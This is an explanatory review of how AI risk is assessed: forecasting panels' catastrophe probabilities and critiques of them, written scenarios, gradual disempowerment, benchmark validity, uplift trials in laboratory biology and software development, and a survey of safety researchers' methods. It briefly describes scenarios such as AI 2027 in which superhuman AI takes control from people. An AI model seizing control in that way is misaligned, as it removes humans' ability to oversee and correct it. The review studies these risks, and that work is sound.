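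The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares both groups' forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. But superforecasters did as well as experts over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, so their short-range record gives no clear reason to trust one group's long-range forecasts over the other's. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction.

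### Panels in 2025 and 2026

FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers. One of the tournament's questions used a similar definition, so the figures are roughly comparable.

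| Group | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 10% |

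"Slow" here means that by 2030 AI is still only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

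Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

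Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study defines a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy. This lower threshold explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. FRI's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. That is less than Saeri and colleagues' panel gave to one kind of risk alone, although 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Only the Delphi study counts intangible harms, and its experts rated only risks in their own fields, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the specialists they chose may be less well calibrated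 than practised forecasters.

The experts did not estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, and readers can't find it by adding the 18 figures together. With a 10% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all depended on the same underlying event.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all such probabilities. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and think each fails for AI existential risk.

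An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution as a reference class for AI, but neither comparison can establish whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. An astronomer can deduce the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from a theory. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics shows roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has such a theory for AI, so forecasters rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

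We often trust people's judgement because they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to show why a good record would not be much reason to trust forecasts of rare disasters. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. They answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If it rains, a forecaster who said 80% scores −0.22, and one who said 20% scores −1.61.

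F deserves to win, but her advantage is tiny. The true probability is below 1% on only one question in a hundred, and G loses roughly 0.01 points on each of those, so F's average lead over all questions is about 0.0001. The scores also vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, which gives an average of N scores a random error of about √(0.1/N). After a million forecasts that error is 0.0003, still larger than F's lead. Her lead becomes detectable after about a hundred million forecasts, when the error falls to 0.00003. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it takes about a trillion.

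The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how long the habit takes to show up in an overall score. Someone who suspected G could check her 1% forecasts separately. The true probabilities of those events average 0.5%, so for 2,000 of them, her forecasts would imply about 20 occurrences, but about 10 would be expected. A few thousand questions about rare events would be enough to reveal the habit. But nobody has a few thousand questions comparable to human extinction, and a forecaster who is good at predicting plane crashes may be no good at predicting extinction. The objection therefore rests mainly on the lack of a reference class, and it seems strong on that point.

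Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, where colleagues reinforce the fear. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, but almost no penalty to one who says 1% for something that never happens.

### Replies, and a test on AI progress

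Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, but in words like "unlikely", which readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but don't say what probability they would consider negligible. Stated probabilities let others compare forecasters, see which events changed their minds, and notice who is repeatedly wrong. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators were still contradicting one another. The invasion began thirteen days later. However, a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked against the outcome in time to be useful.

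A second reply is that unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about AI, and someone who cared more about avoiding disaster could put the burden on developers.

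Forecasts of AI progress offer a partial test, since both sides value a record of such forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

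Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, against an actual score of 40.7%, but the median forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere keep failing. In the summer of 2026, the best forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

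Todd scored forecasts of AI progress and revenue, not catastrophe, so his results cannot show whether the 3% or the 0.38% estimate was more accurate. They weaken the case for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who insisted on using the numbers should defer to superforecasters on AI. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that milestones would be much easier to forecast than disasters. The forecasting errors were large, although defenders of numerical forecasts can say that stating numbers made those errors visible.

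Underestimating AI progress could also mean underestimating risk, if FRI's panel is right about how the two are connected. Suppose someone accepts the panel's risk figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and treats those two speeds as the only possibilities. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall risk estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she raises that chance to 60%, her estimate rises to 6.8%, even though she has learned nothing new about how AI might kill people and the 2% and 10% are as hard to check as before.

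### Written scenarios

Even a correct probability would not be enough for a government to decide what to do. The 2% and 10% are conditional forecasts, and Alexander explains why these can mislead. If the Democrats win an election during a recession, the economy may be bad afterward even though they didn't cause it. Similarly, a reckless race between companies might cause both rapid progress and poor safety. A law that slowed progress without changing the race might then reduce the risk by much less than the gap between the two figures. To judge such a law, people need an account of how the catastrophe would happen.

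Some writers describe how an AI catastrophe could happen in the form of a story. The best known is *AI 2027*, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It narrates a few years of AI development that end with superhuman systems able to take control from people. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and later assessed it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Because these stories include dates, readers can check them against events. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. So far that supports only the early part of the story, about how capable AI becomes, because the step from capable systems to a takeover has not been tested.

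Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. "AI causes a catastrophe in 2031 by taking over a power grid" cannot be more probable than "AI causes a catastrophe", because the second statement covers every way AI could cause one. Yet people often judge the more detailed scenario more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, has only about an 11% chance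 of coming true in full, even though each step may seem reasonable to a reader.

Sceptics can underestimate the risk of catastrophe by splitting a scenario into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won the nomination, and Silver's mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent. A catastrophe could also happen in many ways, so rejecting one scenario does not rule out the others.

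A written scenario sets out a causal argument that other people can criticize, though it is a poor guide to probability. Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% may have different disasters in mind without knowing it. If each writes a scenario, they may find that one fears the theft of AI models and the other fears a government that uses AI to spy on its citizens, and those dangers call for different precautions. Readers can also question a particular step, such as why nobody in the story switches the system off.

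### Catastrophes without a decisive moment

*AI 2027* describes what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a decisive risk, in which extremely capable AI causes disaster fairly suddenly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Her own illustration combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Suppose that years of forged videos have taught people to disbelieve official announcements, and that automation has left many of them poor and angry. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity for a month. The government announces rationing, but few people believe it or comply. Ten years earlier, the same attack might have caused a month of hardship but no lasting damage.

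On this view, harms that safety researchers tend to treat as minor or outside their field can contribute to an existential catastrophe. Someone who assessed forged videos, job losses and cyberattacks separately might find each tolerable and miss their combined effect. But the argument depends on damage building up faster than people repair it, and societies have recovered from wars and depressions. Kasirzadeh explains how accumulated harms could cause a collapse but does not show that this is likely.

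Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a quieter route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on officials who could refuse to cooperate. If AI does all of this work more cheaply, those who run firms and states have less reason to keep everyone else content. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about countries that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore citizens they don't need to tax.

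The process can happen without a hostile AI or any single bad decision. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to one that replaces them, and a country that slows down fears falling behind its rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Kulveit and colleagues, who attribute the danger to "complex interactions between multiple societal systems". For example, wealth from automated firms can buy political influence, and the resulting laws can speed up automation. A Bayesian network cannot contain such feedback loops. Saeri and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why some risks in their study remained high even with sensible precautions. Their panel estimated the probability of catastrophe from concentrated power at 18% without such precautions and 11% with them.

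Forecasting questions can leave out gradual disempowerment. The 2022 tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, so a participant who thought gradual disempowerment very likely could still have answered 0.38%. AI Impacts included a permanent and severe loss of human power in its question, but left each researcher to decide what would count.

Critics can question whether people would let it happen. Voters who lose their jobs keep their legal rights, which they could use to tax automated firms or to own shares in them. AI advisers might also help ordinary people defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last once governments no longer depended on the people protected. The disagreement is partly about how far institutions have served people because they needed them, and how far because of law and habit. Some of the early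 steps would show up in ordinary statistics, such as the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of government revenue that comes from taxing their wages. A long fall in both would support the argument, although workers' share of income had already fallen in many countries before AI could have caused it.

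## Benchmarks and controlled trials

Researchers can also test today's AI systems directly. The cheapest way is to use a benchmark, which is a standard test. Risk modellers use benchmarks to judge how much a system could help a criminal. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, consists of word problems in grade-school arithmetic, and a model gets a point when its final answer exactly matches the right one. Its designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. GSM8K may lack construct validity for a model trained on its problems, because that model could score well from memory.

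Even a valid score is evidence only about the model, and several other things must be true for harm to follow. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Suppose a model gets 90 of them right, and someone concludes that it would help an untrained person do something dangerous in a laboratory. That conclusion depends on several assumptions: that the 100 tasks are typical of laboratory work, that the untrained person would ask the right questions, notice the model's mistakes and be physically able to carry out the instructions, and that a search engine wouldn't have helped just as much. For harm to follow, the person must also want to cause it, and nobody must stop them.

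People often fail to get the best out of a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

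*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on construct validity. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, followed by screening by a language model and then by human reviewers, narrowed these to 445 articles that each introduced a language model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each article.

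| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Choose tasks only from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts that experts define in different ways or not at all. "Harmlessness" is one example, so two benchmarks of harmlessness may measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Statistical tests were also rare, which matters because luck could easily explain why one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 76.

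The choice of test items can hide a harm. The invented benefits office's software wrongly flags one claimant in 200. If the vendor had tested it only on people with monthly pay, because their records were easiest to get, it would have found an error rate of one in 740. Although correct for those claimants, that figure would have badly understated the risk to the cleaner, whose chance of a wrong flag was one in 20. Testing the software alone would also have missed the automatic freeze and the late letter.

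Bean and colleagues' counts are imprecise, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out AI companies' unpublished tests and everything since 2024.

### Why trials need people

Researchers in explainable AI built methods for showing why a system had reached a decision, assuming that people who could see the reasons would decide better. Experiments with users later showed that explanations can increase over-reliance on the system and make decisions worse, as Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recount in *Studying People to Study AI*. Bo and colleagues fear that AI safety researchers will repeat the mistake on a larger scale by investing in technical fixes for harms before anyone has studied how those harms affect people.

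The benefits office could test for over-reliance with a randomised controlled trial. Suppose several such offices are considering adding a short explanation to each fraud flag and want to know whether it would help caseworkers catch wrong flags. A computer decides at random which flags get an explanation. Comparing offices that already show explanations with offices that don't would be unreliable, because the first group might also have more staff. Auditors later find 1,000 wrong flags in each group of the trial. Caseworkers caught 600 of those without an explanation and 500 of those with one.

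For any one flag, there are two possible outcomes. Let Y(1) be 1 if the caseworker would catch the mistake with an explanation and 0 if she would miss it, and let Y(0) be the same for a flag without one. The effect on that flag is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because each flag either has an explanation or doesn't. But the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

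The averages on the right can come from different groups if the groups are alike. Flags received explanations at random, so the groups should differ in workload, paydays and everything else only by chance, and those differences mostly average out in large groups. The explanations therefore lowered the catch rate by about ten percentage points.

An uplift trial works the same way, but with access to AI instead of the explanation. Despite the name, uplift can be zero or negative.

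### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest and longest trial of novices doing complex laboratory biology with and without language models. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resembled a sensitive procedure, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

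Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists had predicted 27% and superforecasters 12%. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result does not rule out that the models made a difference.

The difference between the groups was clearer in partial progress. The tasks had 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices modestly, and a very large effect is unlikely.

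*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing figures such as this 1.4 and the fourfold gain in Zhang and colleagues' study, because answering a question correctly on a screen and completing a piece of laboratory work are different achievements. The gap between the two figures therefore does not establish that laboratory work cancels most of the benefit. The paper also recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. An organised group with trained staff might benefit much more from the same advice than a lone novice would.

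One explanation for the weak result was that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by practice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had also often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Better models don't improve a novice's manual skills, but they give less bad advice, so the same trial might well find more uplift today.

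### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI and productivity, run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. They could use AI on 136 tasks and not on the other 110.

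Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and outside machine learning specialists 38%.

Suppose a task would have taken a developer 100 minutes without AI but took him 119 with it. If he thinks AI cut the time by 20%, he must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes.

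The trial does not show that self-report is worthless, since the developers also reported the task times. They reported fairly accurately how long they had worked, and Becker and colleagues checked part of this against screen recordings. They were also reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. They erred when comparing how long tasks took with AI to how long the same tasks would have taken without it, which none of them had observed. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which can be true even if the work took longer.

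The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 in one demanding setting. The developers knew their large, old projects so well that AI had little to add. In an earlier trial, 96 Google engineers worked on a complex task chosen for the study. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

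*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that arose soon after METR began a second trial in August 2025. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

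The study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In METR's (2026) raw results, ten developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI (range: 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 newcomers were 4% faster (range: 15% faster to 9% slower). Both figures are probably too low, since the people and tasks missing from the study were the ones AI would have helped most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards these data as very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

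Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on self-report. In a survey METR (2026) released in May, the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, gave every participant AI to avoid refusals to work without it. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same piece of software and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Developers may accept this design more readily, but it can only compare one model with another, so it can't estimate what AI adds compared with having none.

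### What makes these trials difficult

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. Most worked in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company. The 16 trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and biology was the most common subject.

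Several researchers doubted that their tasks were realistic. One, who was designing a trial of cyberattacks, asked who would care about the uplift if the test environment didn't resemble the real world. Researchers also have to narrow a task to make it manageable, and finding no uplift on one route to a harm doesn't rule out uplift on another. Hong and colleagues' trial, for instance, left out setting up a laboratory. Researchers can't recruit actual attackers either, so they use students and professionals, whose motives are quite different.

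Researchers can't easily keep a control group from using AI, because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas an experimental drug is hard to get outside a trial. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, but four of the 76 people in their control group admitted to using AI occasionally. Some practitioners suggest letting participants admit this without penalty at the end of a trial, so that researchers can exclude their data. Participants also know whether they have AI, unlike patients who may be taking a placebo, and their expectations can affect how they work.

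Models change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, and the earlier version was no longer available. If some participants get the new version before others, the comparison between groups may be unfair. If everyone in the AI group gets it at once, the comparison still holds, but the result reflects a mixture of models. Hong and colleagues gave their participants new models as companies released them, including two in the last three weeks of the trial. Companies could help by keeping a fixed version available until a study ends.

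The results also go out of date quickly as models and users change, and repeating a trial on a new model means recruiting new participants. One interviewee pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, while the question for safety is often how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. A trial cannot measure that, though researchers can get closer by training participants first or recruiting people who already use AI heavily.

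### What an average hides

In the invented trial, caseworkers caught 500 of 1,000 wrong flags with explanations and 600 without them. The explanations may have misled caseworkers on 100 flags and made no difference to the rest. Or they may have misled caseworkers on 300 flags and alerted them to 200 mistakes they would otherwise have missed. The totals are the same in both cases, so they can't show which happened, but explanations harm three times as many claimants in the second.

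Researchers can look for differences between groups they have thought to record, such as claimants paid every four weeks. Hong and colleagues checked whether experience with biology or with language models changed the effect of AI on one task, and found no clear sign that it did. But splitting the trial's 153 participants into subgroups makes each group very small, so the researchers could have missed a real difference.

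Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 5,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about an 82% chance of including no cases. This is especially worrying in trials of chatbot use and wellbeing, where the people most at risk may be a small minority. Researchers also can't ethically expose people to serious danger just to measure how often it harms them.

An average doesn't show how a harm came about either. Mediation analysis is meant to show this by splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Suppose caseworkers skip the claimant's full file on 30% of wrong flags when no explanation is shown and on 50% when one is, and that skipping the file raises the chance of missing a mistake by 35 percentage points. The extra skipping then accounts for 0.20 × 35 = 7 points of the 10-point fall in the catch rate.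 The other 3 must have another cause, perhaps that caseworkers read the file less critically after seeing an explanation.

The offices could then require caseworkers to open the file before seeing the explanation. But caseworkers weren't randomly assigned to skip the file. Those in a hurry may skip files and also make more mistakes on the files they open, in which case the 35 is too high and the rule would help less than expected. To find out, the offices would need a second trial that applies the rule to randomly chosen flags.

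Comparing participants by how much they used AI has the same weakness when they choose the amount themselves. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success on the one task they could analyse. But people who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from AI. A better comparison would randomly assign people to, say, no access, one hour a day or unlimited access. If results improved steadily with access, that would be stronger evidence that AI was responsible.

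Becker and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to explain the developers' slowdown. They labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and found that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In interviews and notes, they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including this lack of knowledge, and evidence against six. They treat these findings as only suggestive, because the trial was too small to test so many explanations reliably on subsets of its data.

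Asking participants about their experience can also expose a fault in a trial. In METR's second study, between 30% and 50% of developers said in a survey that they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The recorded times could not have revealed this, because they covered only the tasks that developers submitted.

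## Why AI safety research favours quantitative methods

Most AI safety studies test a model alone, and few involve people as METR's trials do. Critics complain that the field prefers whatever it can count. This complaint combines separate claims that researchers neglect people, interviews, or the causes of harm, and any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a randomised trial uses numbers to study people, and an engineer can look for causes in a model's inner workings without involving anyone else.

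AI safety favours quantitative methods partly because of its history. The field took shape in the mid-2010s around alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, which researchers often stated mathematically. Many of them worried mainly about systems that did not yet exist. AI ethics gained momentum when systems already in use began to cause visible harm, and its researchers more often interviewed the affected communities or involved them in the research. The two fields developed their methods largely separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose analysis Bo and colleagues cite, find that researchers on the two sides variously confront each other, ignore each other, work side by side on separate topics, or try to bridge the gap.

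### A survey of 93 researchers

In a study published in August 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 were technical researchers, who train, test and analyse models; 26 were sociotechnical researchers, who mostly use methods from psychology and social science; 25 specialised in governance; and 10 specialised in philosophy and ethics. Bo and colleagues defined "human research" as any study that collects data directly from people, from fieldwork and interviews to randomised trials.

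Participants rated how often they did each kind of human research and how much they would include it in their work if they could. In every discipline and for every kind of method, they wanted to do more human research than they did. Sociotechnical researchers did more of it, and wanted to do more of it, than technical or governance researchers.

That gap is weak evidence on its own. Respondents can easily say they would like to do more fieldwork, and people who answer a survey about human research probably like such research more than their colleagues do. Comparisons between disciplines are more informative because everyone answered the same questions.

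The survey also described four risks: programmers losing their skills, biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, the loss of smaller languages, and human extinction. For each risk, participants rated the usefulness of four methods, some involving people, such as trying out a new feature with users, and some not, such as building a benchmark. For a serious harm that was already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than the others on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, 0.33 points smaller for future harms and 0.38 points smaller when the risk was low. It was also 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers than among sociotechnical ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

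If these effects add up, as the statistical model assumes, a technical researcher would still prefer human methods by 0.42 points for biased decisions. For human extinction, the preference would shrink to 0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09 points. Technical researchers therefore did not dismiss research with people. The estimated effect of time is based on only two future risks, extinction and the loss of languages. For extinction, the options involving people were to work with expert testers or to interview teams that had deployed powerful systems. Participants may have doubted those suggestions more than human research in general.

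Participants also rated how much various obstacles had kept them from doing human research.

| Obstacle | Average rating (0 = no impact, 4 = high impact) |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of access to participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to run such a study | 1.6 |
| Doubts about its usefulness or robustness | 1.2 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

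One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had a complete proposal for a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000, but dropped it after losing a major grant. The usual difference is smaller, since neuroscience is an expensive way to study people and twenty interviews might cost a few thousand dollars. The time these studies take is harder to reduce. One researcher had to recruit participants repeatedly because scammers kept signing up. Another described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result "and then it's done".

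### Testing the criticism

Bo and colleagues conclude that the field "privileges measuring the likelihood of harm" and overlooks how harm unfolds and what people experience. Their survey supports only part of this conclusion. Its scenarios compared research that involves people with research that doesn't. They found no significant difference between quantitative and qualitative human research in what participants did or wanted to do. The only significant preference between types of human research was for studies in real settings over laboratory studies.

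The scenario ratings also don't show how much researchers value experiential accounts, because none of the sixteen methods was an interview with someone whom an AI system had harmed. Some of the methods that involved people were quantitative, such as tracking employees' scores on programming tests over several years.

Evidence of a bias towards numbers comes mainly from the interviews and earlier literature. A researcher in industry complained of an "obsession with a single metric" and called the usual scales from 0 to 100 arbitrary. A technical student thought that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate. A sociotechnical researcher said that colleagues needed to hear why a careful study of ten people is worth doing. Several technical researchers who wanted studies with people preferred uplift trials, which produce a number. Another interviewee said that reports on red-teaming,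 in which testers try to make a model misbehave, often describe successful attacks in too little detail for anyone to reproduce them.

These remarks fit the conclusion, but they come from 17 volunteers who were probably already interested in human research. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and their own networks. Only seven of the 93 survey participants worked in industry, although companies produce much of the most influential research, and more than nine in ten worked in North America or Europe. Bo and colleagues expect the true divide between disciplines to be wider, because the strongest sceptics of human research probably stayed away. That is plausible, and their absence would also lead the study to overstate the whole field's interest in human research.

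Critics would be more accurate to say that safety researchers study models closely and the people around them much less. "Likelihood" is probably the wrong word for what the field measures. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly assess only a model's capabilities, which are a hazard and not yet a risk. Technical researchers also study mechanisms, but mostly those inside the model. An engineer could find the payday error in the benefits office's software without ever meeting a caseworker.

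Bo and colleagues warn that requiring every safety study to include human participants could produce "human-washing", where people are involved superficially so that a study looks sound. For example, the benefits office could show its software to six claimants for an hour, ask them whether it seemed fair, and announce that it had consulted the public, without learning anything about frozen payments. Some interviewees thought that existing trials with people were already too badly designed to answer their research questions. Bo and colleagues would rather funders budgeted for the real cost of human research and universities gave students a second supervisor who knows how to do it.

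### The case for numbers

Researchers also have good reasons to want numbers. Anyone with a limited budget has to compare risks and remedies, as the engineer did with her generators. The cleaner's account would show why the benefits office should spend money on preventing wrongful stoppages, but not whether correcting the payday error would spare more people than hiring another reviewer. Jackson and colleagues make the same case for society, where governments must weigh risks from AI against older threats such as conventional cyberattacks. Estimates can also show which uncertainty matters most, and therefore which study to fund next.

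Rules are also easier to enforce when they use numbers instead of undefined words such as "meaningful". Suppose a company promises that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, will succeed. If an inspector makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed, the company has broken its promise.

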